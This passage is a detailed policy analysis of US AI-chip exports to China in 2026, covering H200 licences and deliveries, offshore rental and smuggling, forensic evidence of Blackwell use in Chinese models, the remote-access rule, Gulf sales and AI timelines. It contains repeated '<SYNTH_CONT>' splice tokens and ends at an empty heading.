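IFP's H200 forecast started from its B30A model. It assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much as they would have spent on B30As but get only 70 percent as much compute. It also added up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and some smuggled Blackwells. The 21-fold US lead that IFP expected if China got no American chips assumed that American companies ran their Blackwells on 8-bit numbers, and the 49-fold lead assumed that they could fully use the 4-bit mode. With unlimited H200 sales, the lead would be between 4.0 and 1.3 times on 8-bit numbers, or between 6.7 and 2.1 times with the 4-bit mode. (IFP's summary gives 1.2, not 1.3, as the lowest figure.)

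The higher number in each range is for the case where Chinese buyers spend the equivalent of 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output. On IFP's assumptions, that money would buy about two million H200s before any subsidy.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire, a specialist in technology policy, thought Nvidia might sell China three million H200s in 2026. He also based his estimate on the share of revenue Nvidia had earned in China before the controls. He expected sales on that scale to at least triple the compute China could add at home that year.

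IAPS assumed that exports would reach the cap and calculated that 890,000 chips would raise China's processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline of at most about 356,000 H100-equivalents. This is too low to include everything Chinese companies already had, so it presumably covers only one year's new Chinese chips. Epoch AI later estimated 880,000 for Huawei alone. With that figure as the baseline, exports at the full cap would roughly double the year's additions.

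All these forecasts estimated what would happen if China bought a certain number of chips, so low sales don't prove the calculations wrong. But the numbers were plausible only if Beijing allowed the imports. IFP argued that Chinese companies would have strong reasons to buy H200s, since no Chinese chip could match them and Beijing had not restricted the H200. Michael Horowitz, writing alongside McGuire, warned that Beijing might reject the H200 as it had rejected the H20.

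### Approvals and deliveries

At the start of 2026, Chinese companies reportedly had about two million H200s on order. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing data that the government normally keeps confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), American chipmakers had asked to ship 3.4 million chips and received approval for more than 879,000.

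Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, gives the exact number of approvals as 879,868 and breaks down some of them. Nvidia could send 75,000 H200s each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. AMD could send similar numbers of its own chips to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, and another 75,000 to the ride-hailing company DiDi. Other approved buyers included Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. (The Pentagon lists several of the buyers as linked to China's military.)

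The total is within about 1 percent of IAPS's estimate of the cap. The bureau may have approved chips until it reached the limit, but the match could also be a coincidence. The released records covered only December 2025 to May 2026 and still listed the orders as "not shipped".

Deliveries started slowly. In May, about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler was counting chips sent to Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

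In August 2026, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks. By early November, several large internet companies had received about that many, according to one unnamed source in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong.

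A delivery of 10,000 H200s was useful to a company that got one, but much smaller than the deliveries IAPS had considered. IAPS estimated that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month. By the same calculation, 10,000 could serve about 80 million. DeepSeek would need 280,000 H200s to match the compute that the Colossus 2 data centre had in March 2026.

The episode involved seven different quantities, which are easy to confuse because each is a number of chips:

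| Quantity | Reported number |
|---|---|
| Permission from Washington, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 (H200s and MI325Xs) |
| Permission from Beijing | possibly fewer than 200,000 H200s |
| Orders from Chinese companies | about 2 million H200s |
| Production | about 950,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 or made by early March 2026 |
| Delivery to Hong Kong storage | about 600,000 H200s |
| Delivery to companies on the mainland | about 10,000 H200s each for several companies |
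| Use | no public count |

Only chips in use add to Chinese-accessible compute, so the 600,000 in Hong Kong don't count yet, even if a Chinese company has paid for them. Their owners can't run them there because Hong Kong lacks the electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

### What $2.4 billion of sales means

A second estimate of deliveries comes from Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If all were H200s at $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips. Nvidia did not say how much of the revenue came from H200s, and the estimate excludes AMD's chips.

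These sales can't include all 600,000 stored chips, because the average price would then be only $4,000. But if Kessler's July testimony was right, nearly all of the chips reached Hong Kong after he gave it. Nvidia may still own most of them, since a company normally records a sale only once the buyer controls the goods. The estimate of 600,000 may also be too high.

The sales brought in about half of what Nvidia had earned from the H20 in the quarter of the 2025 ban, but they supplied more compute, because 89,000 H200s have more computing power than 400,000 H20s. They made up just over 2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter they were made, which Mathur (2026) put at $107.6 billion in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*.

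### How much of the predicted compute arrived

The number of H200s on the mainland is uncertain, but a range is enough to check the forecasts. ByteDance and Tencent together received about 20,000. If "several" companies means five, and they averaged the same amount, the total is about 50,000. If all of the $2.4 billion was spent on H200s that reached the mainland, the total is about 90,000. Three people told Reuters that small quantities also came through intermediaries and indirect routes, but they did not say how many.

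The table compares these totals with the forecasts and shows their effect on the US lead in new compute. The lead figures are based on the United States getting three-quarters of the 33 million H100-equivalents that the world may add in 2026, and Huawei making 880,000. Without any H200 exports, the lead would be about 28 to 1.

| H200s reaching the mainland | Share of IAPS's 890,000 | Share of the 2 million ordered | Share of McGuire's 3 million | US lead |
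|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 27.5× |
| 50,000 | 5.6% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 26.6× |
| 90,000 | 10% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 25.5× |
| 650,000 (50,000 plus the Hong Kong stock) | 73% | 33% | 22% | 16.2× |

The chips delivered provided at most about a tenth of the compute that IAPS considered possible, and about 3 percent of McGuire's figure. They reduced the US compute lead only slightly, whereas three million H200s would have cut it to about 6 times. An extra 50,000 H200s add less than 2 percent to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use.

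A lead of 25 to 28 times is within IFP's range for a year without sales, but this is partly luck, because IFP seems to have underestimated both Chinese and world output. By TPP, the Chinese output it expected equals about 570,000 H100s, much less than Epoch later estimated for Huawei alone. The table leaves out other Chinese designers and smuggled and rented chips. Including them would reduce the lead, and in IFP's own model smuggling alone can make a large difference.

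### Why Beijing kept the chips out

Chinese companies still wanted the H200. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Buyers would not pay that much if they could easily import H200s for $27,000 each or get Chinese chips that did the same work.

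Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy limited quantities of H200s to train models, according to a report in The Information relayed by CNA. The officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference. This split makes technical sense, because Huawei has designed some of its newer chips for inference, while Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training. It is also consistent with IFP's first explanation for the H20 ban, that Beijing restricts imports to create demand for Chinese chips.

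IFP expected Beijing to relax such restrictions once Huawei had no more chips to sell, but that prediction was wrong, at least up to November 2026. Huawei seems to have been selling everything it made in 2026, yet Beijing still admitted only small batches of H200s. Beijing may care more about avoiding dependence on American suppliers than about having as much compute as possible this year.

Beijing may also have been bargaining for better chips, as IFP suggested about the H20. Horowitz predicted that China might respond to the H200 offer by demanding Blackwells. Trump's comments after his November meeting with Xi Jinping would have given Beijing some reason to wait, but the public evidence doesn't show that it refused the H200s to get better chips.

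Meanwhile, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with American export limits, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If each card stays below the threshold of 4,800 TPP, it has at most 0.3 of an H100's computing power, so three million could add up to about 900,000 H100-equivalents. The order could supply as much raw compute as all the H200s that IAPS thought the cap would allow, although the cards would be harder to combine for large training runs. It is still only an order, and Beijing stopped purchases of a similar card in 2025.

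### Nvidia's halt and the Shenzhen summit

On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* noted the growing scrutiny of Nvidia's business in China after Jensen Huang's resignation the week before. Nvidia's board announced that it had set up a committee to oversee export compliance.

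The halt came a day after Washington issued its rule on remote access, but that rule didn't revoke the H200 licences. Nvidia also didn't give up much expected revenue by stopping. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited by The Vanguard USA, said China had already refused most deliveries. Nvidia therefore had a business reason to stop as well as a political one.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Afterwards Trump told Fox News that he did not want to stop companies like Nvidia from selling their chips. He said he might allow sales of Blackwells to China in two or three years, once Nvidia had a newer product. JawaPos' *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok* (2026) noted that the government had made no formal decision. If it allowed the sales and Beijing agreed, China would get chips more than three times as fast as the H200.

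Beijing did not retaliate immediately against the new American rules, although its commerce ministry had promised countermeasures. *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 25 November that China had extended a pause on its export restrictions for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics. Beijing was waiting to see how Washington would enforce the rules. Trump and Xi might meet again in Miami in December, according to *Business opportunity or security threat?* (Myre, 2026).

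The stored chips could still change the outcome. If Beijing let in 600,000 H200s, they would add about 21 percent to ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute available to Chinese companies, or 13 percent to IFP's higher estimate of 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Once the chips arrived, the companies could install them much faster than Huawei could make chips with the same total compute. The chips matter less the longer they stay in storage, but Beijing could let them in when Chinese developers need them most. That depends on who owns the chips and whether Nvidia would sell them elsewhere first, and Nvidia has not disclosed either.

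Low imports also don't mean that Chinese companies went without American chips. According to James, most of the H200s that Washington had licensed for them had to stay outside the mainland. When Washington restricted remote access, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). The rule could set them back only if they were relying on chips in other countries.

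## Offshore data centres and sales to third countries

Most of the foreign chips that Chinese companies use outside China are in Southeast Asia. Once a chip has been exported to Malaysia, a Chinese company can rent it over a network or install it in its own data centre, or a smuggler can bring it into China.

### How much compute comes by each route

Renting supplies the most compute, and until November 2026 it was widely treated as legal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Tencent paid a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion in a December 2025 deal for access to 15,000 B200s, which have the computing power of about 34,000 H100s. It also reported that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years. Developers use a chip generation to train leading models for only about four years, so these contracts give customers most of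 the benefit of owning the chips. However, the US government can press a cloud provider in Malaysia to drop a customer, while it can't recover chips that are already in China.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated in November 2026 that rented chips made up about a fifth of all Chinese-accessible compute. In clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, rented chips made up a third of the compute, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated the rented share of the total at more than a third. The newer estimate is lower because the total in the newer model is much higher, at around 6 million H100-equivalents if nearly all rented chips are in large clusters. ChinaTalk calls the new figures illustrative.

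Data on individual sites also suggest that Chinese tenants rent a large amount of compute overseas. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, that probably have Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the compute that Epoch tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants.

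Chinese companies have had much less success getting chips for their own data centres abroad. Since October 2023, US rules have required a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to send 1.12 million H200s to their own sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the rented pool. Under these rules, ByteDance needed a licence to buy an H200 for its own building in Johor, though it could apparently rent a faster Blackwell in a neighbouring one.

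Smuggling is the hardest route to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts with indictments and press investigations, which document nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It estimates a larger total because much smuggling goes undetected.

| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental, April 2026 | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | ChinaTalk's simulation |
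| Rental, November 2026 | about 1,200,000 | – | ChinaTalk's newer model, large clusters only |
| Chinese-owned sites abroad | none approved of 1,120,000 requested | – | ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications |
| Smuggling through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1,600,000 | Epoch AI's estimate from documented cases |
| Smuggling through 2025 | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | ChinaTalk's simulation |

The two smuggling ranges overlap almost entirely, but they aren't independent because they draw on many of the same cases. Trade statistics are another check. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reported that a September 2026 analysis by Epoch found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of chips going to China through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. That would be roughly 100,000 H100s at about $30,000 each.

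Renting and smuggling can involve the same company. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. It built data centres in Southeast Asia and also arranged to send billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation. Export records for such a company can't show whether a chip stayed in the data centre, so an analyst can easily count the same chip as both rented and smuggled.

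### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published evidence that Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips, which they can't legally import. The group examined the weights, or parameters, of models released for anyone to download.

Before training starts, a computer fills a model with random numbers. A formula called Philox generates them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The chip splits this work among its processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. A Hopper has 132, a B200 or B300 has 148, and the versions in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems have 152. The number of cores determines where each random number ends up in the model, so the same seed fills the model differently on chips with different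 numbers of cores.

Training changes most of these numbers but barely changes a few. The researchers looked for a seed and a core count that would reproduce those few. They tried about 6 trillion combinations, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report. The match disappeared when they changed the core and thread counts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

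Six models released since April 2026 matched Blackwells:

| Model | Developer | Matching chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 |

The researchers also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026). They then ran the random-number process on real chips. A B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights, 445 of them exactly, and an H100 failed to reproduce them. The only alternative the researchers found was specially configured AMD hardware, which also needs a licence for China. They ruled this out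 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thought it very unlikely for the others.

This is strong evidence about the chips used to create the starting numbers but weaker evidence about training, because a developer could create the numbers on a few Blackwells and then train the model on other chips. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), the researchers wrote that their findings "do not establish where the chips were located" or how the companies got access to them. The method also can't show who owned the chips, and it works only on models with published weights.

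Outside checking was also limited. DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed the results, but didn't name them. By mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and the public code covered only some of the models.

Mahadik (2026) points out in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that lawful rental could explain all six matches. US officials suspect smuggling in some cases. One told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. In July, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with GB300s and using more of them in Thailand. He did not publish technical evidence, and the new study can't confirm either location.

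Some Chinese developers had not moved to Blackwells. The newest models the group tested from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Zhipu and StepFun still matched Hoppers. The method can't distinguish an H200 from an H800, so a Hopper match doesn't show whether the chip was legal to export.

The group estimated that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months. It put the cost of some of these clusters at $200 million to $300 million, which would buy roughly 2,900 to 4,300 chips at about $70,000 each. These chips equal about 7,000 to 15,000 H100s in computing power, or around 1 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute. The group has little confidence in these numbers. If they are even roughly right, a developer could lose most of its rented chips and still complete a flagship training run, but it would have far fewer chips for experiments and serving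 users.

### The remote-access rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of compute in total. That threshold equals 758 H100s or H200s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). It is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive in a year without a licence.

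A company limited to 758 H100s would need between one and a half and nearly five years to do the same work as the Blackwell clusters in DePue's estimates, which is 9 to 19 times as long as those clusters would take. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings, because the rule counts the combined compute of data centres networked into a single system.

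Nvidia had set a much looser limit earlier in November. It told data-centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. Under that policy, a site with 100,000 H100s could have given Chinese customers nearly half of them.

The rule covers any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance therefore counts as Chinese. The operator also needs a licence if its customer is an intermediary that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

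To enforce this, the bureau expects a chip supplier to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't answer, the bureau presumes the supplier knew of the forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

Under a separate requirement, advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of smuggling, now need a licence whatever their intended use. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month (National Law Review, 2026). A Microsoft data centre in Johor, Malaysia, can therefore receive chips without this licence, but Microsoft would still need a licence to rent large amounts of compute to Tencent.

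The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The exemption could matter a great deal in Johor, where the operator DayOne runs the two largest sites with probable Chinese tenants. DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from an unnamed company that has a leading short-video platform. According to ChinaTalk, the company is probably ByteDance. ByteDance needs many chips to recommend videos, but the same chips can also train models, and an outside inspector would struggle to tell which use they were being put to. Chris McGuire, who forecast large H200 sales, said that a broad reading of the exemption could create a very large loophole.

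The rule as written also leaves out data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed in Virginia has not been exported. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this point. Chinese companies are already exploring access to US and European sites through local firms without obvious ties to China, according to the Wall Street Journal report. Such access to European sites would normally break the rule if the supplier or operator knew who the real customer was.

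### How much compute the rule removes

The rule could affect nearly all of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad in large clusters. The amount they actually lose depends on how much of this compute the rule covers, how many licences the bureau grants and how much evasion it misses. ChinaTalk calls the combined result the rule's effective reach. If the three factors are independent, it is

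Effective reach = share covered × (1 − share licensed) × (1 − share evading)

The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose the rule covers 95 percent of rented compute, the bureau licenses 20 percent of that, and a quarter of the rest continues through front companies. The rule then stops 57 percent of rented compute (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75), and Chinese companies lose access to about 680,000 H100-equivalents. If a broad reading of the recommender exemption cuts the share covered to 50 percent, the rule stops 30 percent and the loss falls to 360,000.

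ChinaTalk converts reach into delay, which is how much later Chinese companies get a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Each additional 10 percentage points of reach adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The first example would therefore delay China by about six months, the figure in ChinaTalk's title, and the second by about three. The delay in the quality of Chinese models would probably be shorter, because their developers can learn from American models or steal them.

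Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis also expects a large effect, saying the rule would shut most Chinese developers out of remote access. Bankers reacted within days and began to reconsider a loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance's use. Earlier in the month, Oracle had cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns.

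It is too early to see the rule's effect on the services Chinese companies provide. In mid-November, DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, but Chinese developers were already short of compute. Moonshot had suspended new subscriptions in July, well before the rule. Operators already serving Chinese companies also have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

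The rule also gives foreign factories fewer ways to certify that chips they make to Chinese companies' own designs need no licence. TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. ChinaTalk's estimate of the delay excludes this effect.

### The dispute over authority

The bureau controls the export of goods, software and technology. A company that rents a chip in Malaysia receives none of these, only the results of the calculations it runs there. The bureau had advised that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" its regulations, as WilmerHale notes. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over cloud access. Congress had not passed the bill when the rule came out, and critics can argue that the bureau would not have supported a bill to grant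 it a power it already had.

The rule's legal argument is based on US jurisdiction over the chip rather than the rental service. Advanced Nvidia chips remain under US jurisdiction after they leave the country, and the bureau can require a licence to transfer them within a foreign country. The rule treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer, even if the chip never moves. Opponents would have to show that letting a different customer log in to a chip doesn't transfer it.

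The argument is strongest for new shipments, because the bureau can attach conditions to an export, and weaker for chips that operators imported years ago. The rule requires existing providers to get a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions, but according to WilmerHale it doesn't identify which prohibition that licence would lift. An operator that never plans to buy another American chip might ignore the deadline.

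The bureau also claims that some past rentals were already illegal. Its October 2023 rule restricted chips exported "for an entity" based in China. The bureau now says that this always covered data centres where such a company bought the chips or used more than half of the compute. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) reports that the bureau advises companies that broke the rule to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deals contestable. Many operators had signed contracts believing that the rule did not cover them, and a court might ask why the bureau waited three years to state its interpretation.

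The rule's origin adds to the doubt about enforcement. The bureau's announcement (BIS, 2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen such a thing. The bureau must now review licences and investigate violations under a rule that other agencies wrote, although this doesn't make the rule invalid.

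### The Gulf and the supply of electricity

A chip that Nvidia sells to Malaysia during a shortage would otherwise go to another buyer, so the sale adds little to world compute. The Gulf states are more likely to be adding to it, because they have cheap energy, money and governments that can approve large sites quickly. An American company may wait years for a grid connection.

Each place can run only as much compute as its chips or powered sites allow, whichever is scarcer. Suppose American companies have powered sites for 100 chips and receive 120, so 20 sit idle. Sending those 20 to a powered building in Abu Dhabi raises the compute running worldwide by 20 chips. But if American companies receive only 90 chips, they can use all of them, and sending 20 to that building takes 20 out of use in America and leaves the world total unchanged.

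The gain in the first case may be temporary. If the American site would have had power six months later, the world gains six months of use from the chips and nothing after that. The gain lasts longer if American companies would otherwise have stopped ordering chips because they had nowhere to run them. The Gulf order would then sustain chip production that would otherwise have fallen. But in 2026, with memory makers sold out in advance, other customers would have taken the capacity.

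The approved volumes are small compared with world production. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, a state-backed AI company in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Counting each GB300 as one B300, the two approvals total about 240,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.7 percent of the computing capacity the world may add in 2026. If all of these chips began running six months earlier than they would have in America, the world would gain the equivalent of 120,000 H100s running for a year.

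The longer-term plans are much larger. In May 2025 the US and the UAE announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with an eventual capacity of 5 gigawatts. OpenAI and its partners planned to use 1 gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 920,000 H100-equivalents for each gigawatt it used. At that ratio, the full campus would hold about 4.6 million, and more with newer chips. The experience with H200 licences is a reason not to count these plans and permissions as installed chips.

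The evidence on whether power or chips was the tighter limit in the United States is mixed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked power and finished buildings. A few months later, Microsoft told investors that it did not have enough chips to meet demand. Both statements can be true if some of its sites lacked power and others lacked chips.

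National totals don't show whether the United States has enough power for its AI chips. ChinaTalk cites an expected 56 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. If the United States has three-quarters of the projected world stock, its chips would need about 43 gigawatts at OpenAI's 2025 ratio, and less if they are more efficient. That would fit within the total, but many data centres do other work, and spare power in one state doesn't help a data centre in another.

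How companies treat old chips is more informative. A company short of electricity has reason to replace old chips with more efficient ones, yet Google's eight-year-old chips were fully in use. Together with the sold-out memory and the backlog for Rubins, this suggests that new chips were scarcer than electricity in most places in 2026. Gulf sales that year therefore probably moved compute to the Gulf more often than they increased the total. They would add more if chip supply caught up with demand before American power supply did, but the memory shortage makes that unlikely for now.

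### Which sales add compute and which reach Chinese users

| Sale or transfer | World compute | Chinese-accessible compute |
|---|---|---|
| New chips to a Gulf site with power, which would have sat idle in America | rises until the American site would have had power | unchanged, unless the operator rents them to Chinese companies or someone smuggles them out |
| New chips to a Gulf site, which an American buyer could have used at once | about unchanged | the same |
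| New chips to a Malaysian site that serves Chinese companies | about unchanged | rises |
| The same Malaysian chips after other tenants replace the Chinese ones | unchanged | falls |
| Chips smuggled into China | about unchanged, minus the time in transit | rises |

The Malaysian cases assume that chip factories are running at full capacity and that the site would otherwise have had other customers. Nvidia says there are other customers for the chips now barred from such sites. If a data centre in Johor loses its Chinese tenants and stands half empty for months, the rule also lowers world compute during that time.

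Chips sold to the Gulf stay out of reach of Chinese users only if someone checks the data centres' tenants. The remote-access rule applies there as it does in Malaysia, and Holland & Knight note that chips bound for the Emirates now need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities. An approved buyer has a reason to comply, since it could lose future deliveries. Smuggling is harder to prevent, but a few large, closely watched campuses are easier to inspect than hundreds of small resellers.

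## Forecasts of when transformative AI arrives, and why the date matters

A million H200s could make a large difference to Chinese companies in 2027 and still have no effect on who leads in transformative AI, if that AI arrives long after the chips are obsolete. The argument that current sales don't matter has five steps:

1. The world's AI compute grows exponentially.
2. Chips sold today therefore become a negligible share of it within a few years.
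3. Only the compute a country holds around the time transformative AI arrives affects the outcome.
4. Transformative AI is many years away.
5. So current chip sales don't matter.

Counts of installed chips support the first two steps of the argument for world compute. The support is less clear for China's compute, because a million H200s would still equal 11 percent of China's stock after three years if that stock grew slowly. The rest of the argument depends on a forecast and on a claim about whether early compute has lasting effects.

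Few people defend all five steps. Brookings relied mainly on the claim that superintelligence is not close. By February 2026, it thought that scaling had hit a wall and that leading models had become hard to tell apart, so strict controls would mostly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market. In its view, a chip blockade would have made sense if a few years' delay let American companies reach superintelligence first and gain a permanent advantage. It also cited GLM-5, a coding model from the Chinese company Zhipu, as built entirely on Chinese chips, though Unemployment Labs later found signs of Nvidia's Hopper chips in the newest Zhipu model it tested.

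A forum post about chip production argued that if AI takes off before 2028, new factories and power plants will come too late to affect where the chips are. It argued that if AI instead adds a few percentage points a year to economic growth, chips will flow to wherever they earn the most, and the countries that use AI best will benefit most. The post was mainly about where companies make chips, and after reading the replies, its author accepted that controls on chip exports would probably matter more than the post had allowed.

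### How timing divides the two sides

In a 2024 Carnegie Endowment article, Winter-Levy used dozens of interviews to sort American views on AI exports into three strategies. Supporters of control want to keep advanced chips and models among a few close allies. Supporters of diffusion want to sell American technology widely before competitors establish themselves. Supporters of leverage would trade access to chips for concessions, such as security standards or distance from Huawei.

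Winter-Levy found that people who favour control and people who favour diffusion often have different expectations about timing. Those who favour control tend to expect sudden breakthroughs soon, which would put the first country to make them far ahead. For them, even a brief delay to a rival may be worthwhile. Those who favour diffusion are more likely to compare AI with electricity, which took decades to spread through economies and armies. If AI follows that pattern, the countries that use it in many industries will gain most, and holding a rival back for two years will achieve little.

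A person's timeline alone doesn't determine their position on export controls. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly can still support controls to deny China's military better computers, and someone who expects transformative AI soon can oppose them for fear of a race. Winter-Levy called the three groups "crude, stylized groupings". The date also affects leverage, since the United States will get fewer concessions for its chips once China can offer other countries good chips of its own.

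### How long each control takes to work

A chip-policy researcher who replied to the forum post objected to dividing the future into "soon" and "late", because different controls take different amounts of time to affect AI. A company needs about 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. A control on chips therefore starts to affect new models after one to two and a half years. It has a quicker effect on how many users a company can serve.

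Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer to have an effect. The researcher estimated that new ones introduced in 2025 would affect chip production in the late 2020s and AI models a year or two later, around 2030. The effects could last well into the 2030s if China still lacked the machines that print the finest circuits. The post's author replied that effects that late would not help someone who expects the decisive events in 2029 or 2030.

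Because of these delays, an H200 sold to a Chinese company at the end of 2026 would contribute to a new model between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, most new sales will come too late to affect its development, though the chips could still run existing models. The roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could be useful sooner because they have already been made.

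On CSIS's view, export controls become more effective over time, which is nearly the opposite of the timing argument's conclusion. CSIS judged that in the near term China could assemble enough smuggled, slowed-down and domestically made chips to match the largest American training clusters. Later, when a single model might need millions of chips, these sources would no longer be enough.

### What the forecasters expect

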